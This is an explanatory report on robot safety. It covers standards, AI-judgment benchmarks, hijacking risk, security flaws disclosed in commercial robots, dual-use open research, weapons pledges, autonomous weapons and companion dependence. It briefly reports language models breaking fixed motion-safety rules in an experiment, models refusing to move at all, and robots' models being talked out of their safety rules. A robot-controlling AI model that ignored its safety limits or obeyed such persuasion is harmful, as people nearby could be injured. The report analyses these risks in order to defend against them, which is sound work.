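Humanoid makers told Mint that they didn't know of anyone their robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the makers have an interest in the answer and many people have never been near a working humanoid. Some of Agility's robots, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. An absence of injuries there shows that the cage works, but is little evidence of what would happen without it.

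### Gaps between the standards

A buyer might expect one standard to cover a humanoid, but the existing standards divide robots by type and place:

| Standard | What it covers | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (2025) | Industrial robots and how companies install them | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Balancing robots |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal-care robots, including servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them | Industrial settings |
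| ISO/CD 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that need active control to stay upright | Homes, care homes and other places open to the public |

BSI, the British standards body, describes the gaps in the first three standards. The fourth is meant to fill the gap for balancing robots, legged or wheeled. ISO lists it as a committee draft, and Mint reports that the expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A care home considering a humanoid will still have to rely on ISO 13482, so it should ask exactly how the manufacturer dealt with the risk of the robot falling.

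#### When safe parts make an unsafe robot

The gap for mobility matters because capabilities interact. An arm fixed to a bench has a known reach, so an engineer can mark the floor around it. If the arm has a moving mass of 10 kilograms and swings at 0.5 metres a second, it would hit a chest with about 250 newtons, which is within the limit for a brief blow. Mounted on a base moving at 0.5 metres a second in the same direction, the arm would hit at 1 metre a second and the force would double to 500 newtons, or more if the weight of the base is behind it. This could happen even if the arm and the base had each passed their own tests.

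The base also lets the arm reach people anywhere on the floor, and a heavy load held out to one side can tip the robot over. If the base has legs, cutting the power no longer stops the arm safely.

A robot with ten capabilities has 45 pairs that might interact like this, and an eleventh capability adds ten more. Most will be harmless, but the reviewer should check how the new capability would change each existing one. The American R15.08 standards help with wheeled robots. According to ANSI, the American standards body, they cover the robot, the system it belongs to and, in a part dated 2026, the user's responsibilities. ISO has only a working draft of its own standard for industrial mobile robots, and the draft excludes robots that balance.

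### Errors of judgment

A robot can move exactly as intended and still hurt someone, for example by handing a hot drink to a small child. Force limits don't prevent this kind of error. Eide and Holt point out that the ISO standards cover collisions and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises that it should decline a request.

Google DeepMind tested this kind of judgment in 2025 with a set of tests called ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe. It has three parts:

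- **Injury:** 319 written scenes that draw on reports from American emergency departments. The model chooses the likeliest injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
- **Video:** 287 AI-generated clips in which a situation turns dangerous. The model identifies the risk and the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints:** 164 AI-generated images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load. The model points to the objects the robot may handle, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation.

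GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenes on average, but the best score for judging what an action would do was about 74%. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. On the constraints test, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Mistakes about what a gripper could hold were among the most common.

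Gemini 2.5 Pro also misjudged the last safe moment to intervene by an average of 0.75 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in that time, and a humanoid would then need up to another second to stop.

In the constraints test, models point at pictures rather than lift real objects, and a robot with a force sensor might notice a heavy box that its AI had misjudged. But the team also removed scenes that its human raters disagreed about, and a real kitchen will contain some of those. The errors were at least partly fixable. After training on 200 examples that taught it to check each object against the rule, one of DeepMind's robotics models broke the rule less often than any of the major models.

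#### The July 2026 results

Those scores are now out of date. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and passes them to another model to carry out. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains on two safety tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting nearby people. Utomo gives the scores:

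| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 had come out only in April, so a buyer who knew only that a robot ran a recent Google model couldn't have known whether the 47% or the 98% figure applied. We also can't conclude that violations fell from 38.6% to 2.1%, because Google hasn't shown that the instruction test uses the same images and scoring as ASIMOV-2.0.

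An accuracy of 93% is still low for a robot in a dining room. If that accuracy held there and the robot judged 100 times during lunch whether someone was within a metre, it would be wrong about seven times. The score doesn't separate false alarms, which waste time, from missed people, whom the robot might hit.

Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the test but gives no scores.

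#### Keeping simple limits out of the AI's hands

Some safety rules don't need judgment. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four language models five fixed rules for directing a humanoid, such as moving at no more than 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre and stopping when a person is within half a metre. The models received typed commands and made-up sensor readings in 40 sessions of 100 commands each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session.

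These are small, older models, and the main results don't involve a moving robot, but the experiment shows how an apparently unrelated change can affect safety. To reduce computing costs, the team shortened the conversation history that each model received. This reduced other behavioural problems in all three models above, but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 a session. Only Gemini consistently slowed to the permitted speed. Other models might refuse to move at all, which is safe but makes the robot useless.

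Bajrami and colleagues recommend that a separate, conventional monitor enforce limits like these, leaving the language model to handle rules that are hard to express in numbers, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. In the order of remedies, the monitor is a guard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* supports this recommendation, describing its models' ability to stop when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

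## Estimating harm from misuse and hijacking

Someone can use a robot to hurt people even if the robot never has an accident. Misuse is harmful use of a working capability by an owner, operator or outsider. Hijacking is taking control of a robot without authority. In both, a person chooses when, where and how the harm happens.

The tea-carrying robot spilled on one trip in 1,000 regardless of who was nearby, but an attacker would wait until it was next to the frailest resident. Safeguards that fail independently in normal use can also fail together under attack. If a speed limiter and a person detector each fail on one trip in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on only one trip in a million. But if both run on the same computer, an attacker who controls it can switch off both, so the second safeguard adds almost no protection.

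A record with no hijackings is weak evidence that a fleet is safe. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks a manufacturer's whole fleet, there is about a 90% chance of ten years passing without a hijacking, which is almost as likely as if there were no risk. The yearly chance can also rise suddenly, for example when someone publishes a security flaw.

### What the capability adds for each actor

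The estimate has three steps: identifying who might misuse the capability, judging how much it adds to what each of them can already do, and multiplying by the number of robots one attack could reach. The second step prevents exaggeration. A robot that can hold a knife adds little for a burglar in the kitchen, who can pick one up himself, but it adds a great deal for a hijacker on another continent.

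Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 home humanoids and wants them to accept remote control, so that a worker can take over when one gets stuck. The first two steps might give the following:

| Actor | Can already | Remote control adds | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Give the robot orders at home | Watching or frightening a partner from elsewhere | 1 |
| Operator (the company's worker) | Do nothing inside the house | Seeing into bedrooms and touching people | Perhaps 20 in a shift |
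| Outsider | Break into one house at a time, in person | Acting inside without travelling or being seen | Up to 10,000 |
| State | Search or bug selected homes | Acting in many homes at once, through the company or against its will | Up to 10,000 |

Authorized operators can misuse a robot too, though buyers tend to think only of outsiders. Perlo and colleagues warn that people inside companies or governments could use robots' data to track someone's movements around the clock.

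Vermeer and colleagues at RAND also sort threats by actor. They think an individual could use hijacked robots to stalk or assault someone, or at worst to cause one mass-casualty event. An organised group might cause several, and a hostile state might attack infrastructure across a country. They give no probabilities, so their list helps identify the actors but not calculate the expected harm.

### One attack, many robots

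For the third step, the average harm in a year is:

chance of an attack × robots it reaches × share of those robots that hurt someone

All the figures here are invented. Suppose that each year one owner or operator in 1,000 uses a robot to hurt somebody. With 10,000 robots, that is 10 people a year. Suppose also that the robots share a flaw, that there is a 1% chance each year of an attacker using it to take over the whole fleet, and that one robot in five would hurt someone before the company regained control:

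1/100 × 10,000 × 1/5 = 20 people a year

So an event that has probably never happened accounts for twice as much expected harm as one that happens almost every month. It would also injure 2,000 people at once, which hospitals would find much harder to handle than the same number of injuries spread over decades.

Nobody has good data for the 1%, but the manufacturer only has to judge whether the yearly chance of a hijacking is clearly below 0.5%, the level at which the two risks are equal.

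The number of robots an attacker can reach is easier to control than the chance of an attack. If a successful attack gave access to only 100 robots, the average would fall from 20 people a year to 0.2, even if attacks were just as likely. Manufacturers differ a lot in how well they limit this reach. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares four-legged robots using public documents and disclosed security flaws. Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots its own cryptographic keys, while Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across the fleet. A buyer can ask whether anything that gives access to one robot would also give access to others.

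### Flaws in robots already on sale

A single security flaw can expose thousands of homes. *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (Kumari) retells The Verge's account of a developer who was trying to control his own robot vacuum and found that about 7,000 responded, in more than 20 countries. The vacuums' shared servers made this exposure possible, but they also let DJI fix the fault quickly without owners having to do anything. At least one other weakness was still under review.

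This appears to be the flaw mentioned earlier, which gave outsiders pictures and sound from people's homes and which the US government cites against foreign robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says at one point that all 7,000 were in American homes, which doesn't match The Verge's account.

A vacuum can spy on people but can't do much to them physically, whereas Unitree's walking robots can. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that one of the company's robot dogs had a backdoor, a hidden means of access. An American congressman called it intentional, but the US government's later assessment, as K&L Gates summarises it, calls it only "potentially pre-installed". Unitree replied that newer models, including its Go2 dog and its humanoids, were unaffected.

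In September, researchers disclosed a different flaw that gave an attacker complete control of the Go2, another robot dog and two humanoids. An infected robot could also take over others nearby without anyone's help. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it, as far as the magazine knows, the first major public case involving a commercial humanoid. Unitree's April statement may have been accurate about the first flaw, but a buyer would have been wrong to take it as general reassurance about the Go2.

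In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that they could take over any Unitree G1 humanoid connected to the internet. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes another flaw in the G1, which lets an attack spread from one robot to another. The researcher tested it on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse with dozens.

These cases are good evidence of how many robots an attacker could reach, but poor evidence of how often anyone would attack or how many people they would hurt. A hijacker is also limited by the robot's physical skill. A humanoid that needs two minutes to fold a shirt for its owner won't be more dexterous for a criminal. But an attacker could still injure someone with a robot that is useless at chores by making it fall. Sabouri notes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot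 miss its footing on stairs.

The US government also cites the April and September 2025 reports as grounds for banning new foreign robot models. But the FCC says shops may keep selling models it has already approved and owners may keep using them, so the ban doesn't fix robots already in homes. K&L Gates adds that manufacturers may update the software of approved robots for a limited period but need a waiver to change the hardware, which could delay repairs that require new parts.

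### Mobility, hands and onboard computing

RAND is most worried about a robot that combines mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. Each removes a different obstacle for an attacker. Mobility lets the robot reach people and places, hands let it use doors, tools and medicine bottles designed for people, and onboard computing lets it act without a driver. Someone who hijacks 10,000 robots that need remote driving must find 10,000 drivers or use a few robots at a time. If each robot can work out on its own how to follow an instruction, one person can direct them all, and cutting the network connection would not stop them.

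The third of these capabilities to arrive can therefore add much more risk than it would alone. On a humanoid that already walks and handles objects well, a faster onboard computer may be the upgrade that deserves the most scrutiny, even though it looks the most harmless. Running the AI in a data centre instead would let the company cut it off in an emergency, but the robot would then need a constant connection, which would give attackers another way in and make the robot unusable whenever the Wi-Fi fails.

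RAND's worst case also requires an attacker who has AGI, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will exist. Today's robots would fail at many of the tasks an attacker gave them. That is somewhat reassuring for one robot but much less so for a fleet, because 5,000 robots would still succeed if half of a fleet of 10,000 failed.

### Where ordinary security is enough

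Most settings don't need special rules for misuse and hijacking. Vermeer and colleagues think existing good practice for computer-controlled machines, properly applied, could deal with the risks in most contexts. A hospital already knows how to keep equipment on a separate network, limit who can log in and install updates promptly. If its delivery robot has no arms and moves at walking pace, those measures guard against most of what a hijacker could do with it, and the hospital's infusion pumps may well be a more attractive target.

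Defences may not be "properly applied", as happened with DJI's and Unitree's products. Sabouri finds that protections for the link between operator and robot are in use in the field, but defences against deceiving the robot's sensors or the operator's headset are mostly experimental. Only 15 of the roughly 130 sources in his survey directly tested anything on four-legged robots, so much of the advice comes from drones and cars.

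Robots that take instructions through a language model are also vulnerable because people can talk such models out of their safety rules. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots share this weakness. Keeping the robot on a separate network doesn't help when the harmful instruction comes from someone authorized to instruct it.

A buyer can reasonably rely on ordinary security if the robot couldn't seriously hurt anyone even under an attacker's control, or if one attack could reach only a few robots that staff can quickly stop by hand. A manufacturer with thousands of strong, connected humanoids in private homes meets neither condition.

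### Open research and dual use

Someone who wants a dangerous robot may not need to hijack one, because much of the software and many of the designs are free to download. Export officials call technology dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for anything made for a good purpose that also has a harmful use its developers didn't intend. Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

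Righetti and Boulanin report that military developers have adapted ROS, the open software that many researchers use to run robots. They also cite Ukrainian drone makers, who use open flight-control software in attack drones, and the Islamic State, which has used commercial drones with open-source software for almost a decade. They point out that military use isn't necessarily misuse. Openness also creates a hijacking risk when developers neglect security, and Righetti and Boulanin report that most ROS users admit to investing too little in it.

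The cases show that people reuse open work for violence, but they don't show how much harder the violence would have been without that work. Most of them involve drones, and Righetti and Boulanin themselves say that cheap commercial drones were the main factor in Ukraine. They propose that the profession keep a systematic record of real misuse, which would help estimate how much difference open work makes.

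They suggest judging a release by how mature the work is and who could use it. A theoretical paper takes much more effort to misuse than a tested software package, and software for flying drones is more worrying than software for a surgical robot. They also worry about general AI models that work on many kinds of robot, since these take less engineering to misuse.

They offer a simple grid as one way to score risks, multiplying likelihood by severity, each on a scale from 1 to 3. A product of 1 to 3 counts as low risk and may need no action, though the grid itself labels a 3 as medium. The grid is a poor tool for fleet hijacking because an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 3) scores the same as a frequent nuisance (3 × 1), although the unlikely event did the most harm in the calculation above.

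Righetti and Boulanin don't want to close research. They describe a range of options between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

- leaving out details that would mainly help misuse
- protecting personal data mathematically, a method called differential privacy
- releasing the work in parts and watching for misuse
- giving access only to trusted people who accept conditions
- publishing a version with fewer functions
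- building in technical limits, such as confining a robot to a set area
- forbidding certain uses in the licence
- asking governments to act

Some of these safeguards are weak against a determined attacker. A terrorist group won't respect a licence, and anyone who can edit open-source software can delete a limit written into it. Trusted access and reduced versions are stronger because they withhold capabilities, but this also affects students without an institutional affiliation.

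For the longer term, the two propose teaching the subject in robotics courses, rewarding researchers who assess risks, screening the riskiest material and agreeing on which uses are unacceptable. Screening could include checking the identity and purpose of people who download certain code, as makers of synthetic genes already do with their customers. The two recognise that laboratories, companies or governments could exploit such checks to close off research, and want clear rules to prevent this.

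The case for openness is that shared software lets small laboratories build on and check one another's work. Righetti and Boulanin write in IEEE Spectrum that losing resources such as ROS would be devastating for robotics. Outsiders who can examine robots also find flaws that the manufacturer has missed or kept quiet about, as they did with Unitree. An American proposal would make such outside examination harder. According to K&L Gates, it would cut the number of foreign robots that may be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40.

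### China's export licences

On November 30, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced that exporters will need licences from December 29 for some of the most capable legged robots and for certain joints, software and technology. The ministry says it is imposing the controls because the items have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, as well as civilian ones, according to Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*. In a statement carried in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), a ministry spokesperson also cited national security and international duties to prevent the spread of weapons.

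A legged robot needs a licence if it meets any one of seven criteria. Besides the limits on speed, jumping and climbing mentioned earlier, these are:

- a weight of at least 80 kg with its battery, or 65 kg without
- stable operation at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below
- communication by radio set or satellite
- a range of at least 15 km

Robots with wheels on their legs have higher limits for speed, range, jumping and climbing. A joint needs a licence only if it was designed for a controlled robot and exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight.

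China's export controls exempt two-legged robots unless someone could assemble them into a controlled machine. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited military potential. RAND would have concerns about that, since its main example of a risky combination is a humanoid. Reuters also reported in September that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military humanoids, including systems that combine mobility, climbing and manipulation. The controls on technology cover dexterous hands for all legged robots, so a company may be able to export a finished humanoid without a licence but need one to export the design technology for its hands.

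The licence is a way of vetting customers. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* explains that China's general rules for dual-use exports require the exporter to document who will use the item and for what. A single licence covers one export to one user and lasts at most a year. A general licence covers many shipments and lasts up to three years, but only exporters with a compliance system and a track record can get one, which favours established companies. Even if a robot falls just short of the limits, the exporter must put its specifications on the customs form, and officials can hold the robot while they check them.

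The rules may have little effect on misuse. An analyst told AP that many of Unitree's robot dogs are light research models that the rules are unlikely to affect, and another said that some manufacturers may move production abroad to avoid the rules. Reuters suggests that China may also want to use its dominance of robot supply chains as leverage. Licensing can keep a robot from a hostile army, but it doesn't fix a flaw that lets a stranger take over an honest buyer's robot.

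### What each remedy costs the honest user

| Remedy | Cost to the honest user | Harm it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out hardware | The robot can never do tasks that need it | Misuse of what remains, such as a camera |
| Limit speed or force | Slower work and lighter loads | Spying, and injuries if an attacker can remove the limit |
| Restrict connections | Less remote help, later updates | Misuse by the owner or anyone on the spot |
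| Vet customers | Paperwork, delay and some unfair refusals | Hijacking, and misuse after resale |

Leaving out hardware is the most dependable of the four, but it usually takes the most away from the user, who loses every good use of the part along with the bad ones. It makes sense to leave arms off a delivery robot that doesn't need them, but a humanoid without arms couldn't do most of the housework it was bought for.

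A speed limit can greatly reduce a robot's kinetic energy while adding little travel time. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot carries 225 joules at 3 metres a second but only 25 at 1 metre a second. If the robot makes 60 trips a day along a 30-metre corridor, the lower speed adds 20 minutes a day. The motors or gears should impose the limit, because a hijacker may be able to change one that exists only in software.

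Vermeer and colleagues suggest that mobile robots accept wireless signals only from authorised sources and receive software updates only while parked at an approved, wired charging station. These measures would make it harder to install malicious software while a robot is working. However, the update rule could delay an urgent software fix until the robot next docks, and neither measure would help if an attacker had already corrupted the official update.

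The manufacturer that wants remote control for its 10,000 humanoids could fit each robot with a switch that keeps the remote-control link physically disconnected until the owner presses it to get the robot help. If 50 robots are connected at any moment, an attack would reach 50 instead of 10,000, and the average number of people harmed by hijacking would fall from 20 a year to one every ten years. But a robot that gets stuck while its owner is at work would stay stuck until the evening.

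## Capabilities refused whatever the evidence

Vetting customers and fitting switches both depend on someone weighing each request on its merits. For a few capabilities, it may be better to refuse them in advance and not reopen the question each time somebody makes a good case. The legislature or company that adopted the refusal can repeal it, but the police captain or ward manager who applies it can't make exceptions.

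### When a fixed rule works better than judgment

Fixed rules and reviewers both get some cases wrong. In a hypothetical example, a state receives 100 requests to arm robots, ten of which would do more good than harm, and its reviewers judge 90% of both good and bad requests correctly. They would approve nine of the ten good requests and nine of the 90 bad ones. If the average bad approval does more harm than the average good one does good, the state should refuse all 100 requests without review. If 50 of the requests were good, the reviewers would approve 45 good ones and five bad ones, and refusing every request would be better only if a bad approval did more than nine times as much harm as a good one did good.

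The case for a fixed refusal is strongest when good requests are rare and the harm is grave or irreversible. It is also stronger when people can easily remove the safeguards, because a buyer may remove a robot's trigger lock after reviewers have approved it. Exceptions can also spread. A police force that gets an armed robot for hostage rescues will have it available for ordinary arrests, and other forces can cite the first approval. Worry about precedent helped to reverse San Francisco's vote on lethal robots.

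Some people also hold that certain acts, such as letting a machine decide to kill someone, are wrong in themselves. If they are right, a low error rate doesn't make the act acceptable. But a rule that rests only on this view won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

Fixed refusals have drawbacks. In the first example, the state gives up nine good uses. Someone also has to define what the rule forbids. And since some people will break the rule, it may stop only those who would have used the capability carefully.

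### Weapons on general-purpose robots

In October 2022 six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. The promise, reported in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), also covers the software they develop for advanced robots. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said he was concerned about individuals fitting makeshift weapons to commercial robots, and that the public had to be able to trust the technology. The need for public trust gave the companies a commercial reason for the pledge as well as an ethical one.

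The pledge allows military and police customers, and Boston Dynamics still works with both. The company lists inspecting unexploded bombs and suspicious packages among the uses of its robot dog Spot. Most of these good uses would be lost if the company refused the customers instead of just the weapons.

Enforcement is weak. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* describes the letter as non-binding. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale do forbid customers to use its products as weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. That gives the company a claim against a customer who breaks the terms, but probably not against someone who steals a robot or buys one second-hand. The company says its commitment isn't enough to deal with all the risks.

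The signatories asked the rest of the industry to make similar pledges, according to Robotics and Automation News (2022). The six original signatories don't include the humanoid makers 1X, Figure, AgiBot and UBTech, or any companies that build robots for war. A note added on December 1 to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) describes a Chinese company's video in which a drone drops off a robot dog with a machine gun on its back.

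#### A proposed ban in Massachusetts

A law could bind companies that haven't signed and customers who haven't agreed to anything. The Massachusetts bill *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* would ban making, selling, using or operating a robot or drone "mounted with a weapon". It would exempt the US Department of Defense, its military contractors, and companies with a waiver from the state's attorney general to test technology that prevents people from arming robots. The bill would also ban using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

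According to The Robot Report, a lawyer from Boston Dynamics and representatives of two robotics organisations testified in support of the bill. The company has good reason to support a law that would hold its competitors to a promise it has already made. But Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) shows that a later version, H.5444, still hadn't passed on July 20, eleven days before the end of the formal session.

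The phrase "mounted with a weapon" covers a robot dog with a gun bolted to its back, but it may not cover a humanoid that picks up a soldier's rifle. Unless the bill defines "mounted" broadly, a court might have to decide. The ban on physical restraint could also cover a care-home robot that grips a confused resident to stop her falling, though few people would want to punish the home for that. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by banning more specific acts, such as firing a weapon or holding someone against their will.

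#### Humanoids for armies

The pledge hasn't kept humanoids out of military programmes. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* draws on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records. One study, from the Chinese military's leading research university, models six robots helping troops clear a building room by room, with equipment that might be available in five to ten years. It doesn't specify the robots' weapons, their rules for using force or how they would treat civilians. Reuters found no evidence that China has given an armed humanoid to an operational unit.

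China's state-owned arms maker Norinco has a humanoid called Fuxi, which a person can control remotely. Norinco describes it as suitable for sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reports that China unveiled a military humanoid on December 3. A humanoid soldier is due to be shown publicly for the first time at an air show in Zhuhai that opens on December 7, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026).

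The American start-up Foundation is more open about wanting to arm its humanoid, Phantom. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that the company sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February to test them in logistics and reconnaissance, and that its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has said weapons tests could begin next year. Foundation says it has about $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. 24 Канал's *США планируют наладить массовое производство гуманоидных роботов, которые будут идти впереди солдат* notes that these contracts pay for testing, not a fleet of combat robots. Foundation currently plans to require a person to confirm any use of a weapon.

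According to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, Pathak argues that an army could send such robots into a building to reach a particular target instead of bombing it. This is a serious argument, because a bomb may kill everyone inside. But it holds only when the army would otherwise have bombed the building. Commanders who no longer have to risk soldiers' lives may order raids they would once have thought too dangerous, and some of the people killed in those raids would otherwise have lived.

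A promise by six companies might keep weapons off the robots that anyone can buy, which matters because police forces and criminals mostly can't commission their own. It was never likely to stop armies, which can commission armed robots from other suppliers.

### Robots that choose and attack human targets

A person decides whether to kill with a remote-controlled armed robot, but a fully autonomous weapon can use its own sensors and software to attack a target without human input at the time. Navies already use such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone should build them to kill people.

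#### The case for allowing them

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood sets out the case for these weapons before arguing against it. Supporters expect robots to aim better than soldiers and process information faster. A robot also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can move closer to check whether someone is holding a rifle or a toy, while a soldier who did the same might be shot.

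Supporters also point out that soldiers get angry. In a US military survey from the Iraq war, 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. A robot wouldn't act out of anger, but it would still carry out a cruel order. The survey also doesn't show how often a robot would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

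#### The argument from necessity

Wood accepts all the supporters' claims about what robots can do, but argues that these abilities count against making robots lethal. The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. An 1868 declaration also states that disabling enemy soldiers is enough for victory, so an army doesn't need to kill a soldier it could disable another way. A robot that can aim almost perfectly and get as close as it likes can shoot a soldier in the leg instead, so the case for letting robots kill gets weaker as they improve.

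Wood agrees that killing may sometimes be necessary, but the robot could then ask a person for permission. Anyone who wants it to kill on its own authority therefore has to show both that killing is necessary and that a person can't make the decision. Wood also considers a softer rule that robots use the least force necessary, even if that is sometimes lethal. He objects that working out the least force requires moral and legal judgment that robots don't have.

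The argument is strongest against the nearly perfect robot that Wood's opponents describe. A real robot might distinguish soldiers from civilians fairly well but be unable to hit a moving leg, and a soldier with a leg wound can often keep shooting. Wood concedes that if lethal robots fought better, the principle of necessity might not rule them out. He would still make the state prove the advantage first, since international law requires states to review new weapons.

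Jamming is another difficulty, because it can cut the robot off from the person whose permission it needs. Wood answers that the robot could still use non-lethal force. He expects this to lead to fewer deaths on average, but he has no data. He would also let people give blanket permission in advance. This undoes much of his proposal, because if a commander approves lethal force before a battle, the robot still chooses whom to kill.

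Wood's argument puts the burden of proof on the army, but the army could meet it with enough evidence. Someone who would refuse these weapons regardless of the evidence needs a different argument. Some philosophers hold that a machine violates people's dignity by deciding to kill them. Others hold that nobody could fairly be blamed for the machine's mistakes. Wood thinks that the first argument depends on intuitions that not everyone shares and that critics have answered the second.

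A more practical argument for a fixed refusal is that the safeguard is easy to remove. A robot that requires a person's approval before firing may need only a software change to fire without it. An army that loses its radio link during a battle would have a strong reason to make that change. But this also makes a ban hard to enforce, because an inspector can't tell from a robot's body whether it requires approval.

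#### National policy and the UN talks

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons but sets conditions, which Reuters summarises as legal review, realistic testing, and appropriate judgment by commanders and operators over the use of force. "Appropriate" judgment doesn't clearly require a person to approve each attack. China's defence ministry said in March that weapons using AI should remain under human control, which is also ambiguous. In 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper discussed letting robots fire on a living target after a human had verified it. This check is stricter than blanket permission, but the target might surrender before the robot fires. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognise surrender, because doing so depends on context and intent.

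Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group had to prepare elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that nearly all the others want. Any treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, and the states most interested in these weapons have the least reason to join.

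### Robots that make people depend on them

A companion robot's harm is less obvious than a weapon's because the robot can appear to be helping. If its maker designs it to keep a lonely man company and he comes to prefer it to his friends, it has harmed him while working as designed. Better sensors and more testing wouldn't help, because a more convincing companion would probably make him more dependent.

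The ethics standard that China proposed in December addresses this kind of harm. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what it would contain:

| Behaviour | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent | Banned |
| "Excessive" emotional companionship | Restricted |
| Intimate physical contact | Allowed if the user actively confirms it |
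| Other emotional interaction | Allowed, with a one-touch way to turn it off |
| Letting users forget that it is a robot | The robot must keep identifying itself while switched on |

The standard would also require informed consent for the use of personal data, automatic protection in private situations and encrypted storage of biometric data. The ministry is still asking for comments on a plan to write the standard, as unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) explains, though many news reports call the document a set of draft rules. Comments close on December 9. The plan covers nine standards and allows 18 months to write them, according to El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides*, so the final text may not appear until mid-2028.

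#### Why consent settles one question and not the other

The proposal lets a user agree to intimate contact but not to a robot that encourages dependence. This distinction is reasonable because a user can agree to be touched and change their mind a minute later. Dependence develops over months and affects the judgment they would use to decide whether to stop. For the same reason, the one-touch switch may do little for those who need it most, since a user who depends on the robot's affection is unlikely to turn it off.

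Consent to touch also has limits. A resident with dementia might agree to be touched without understanding the question, and if a robot asked ten times a day, people would get used to saying yes automatically. A care home would still need its own rule about who can consent and for how long.

Companionship also has real benefits, especially for people who have little of it. The proposal allows for them by restricting only "excessive" companionship, but the reported summary doesn't define the word. An hour of conversation a day might be too much for a teenager with friends but good for a housebound widow. A limit on hours in the final standard would be easy to check but would sometimes be wrong. Judging the effect on each user would be fairer, but someone would have to measure dependence inside people's homes, which conflicts with the privacy rules in the same standard.

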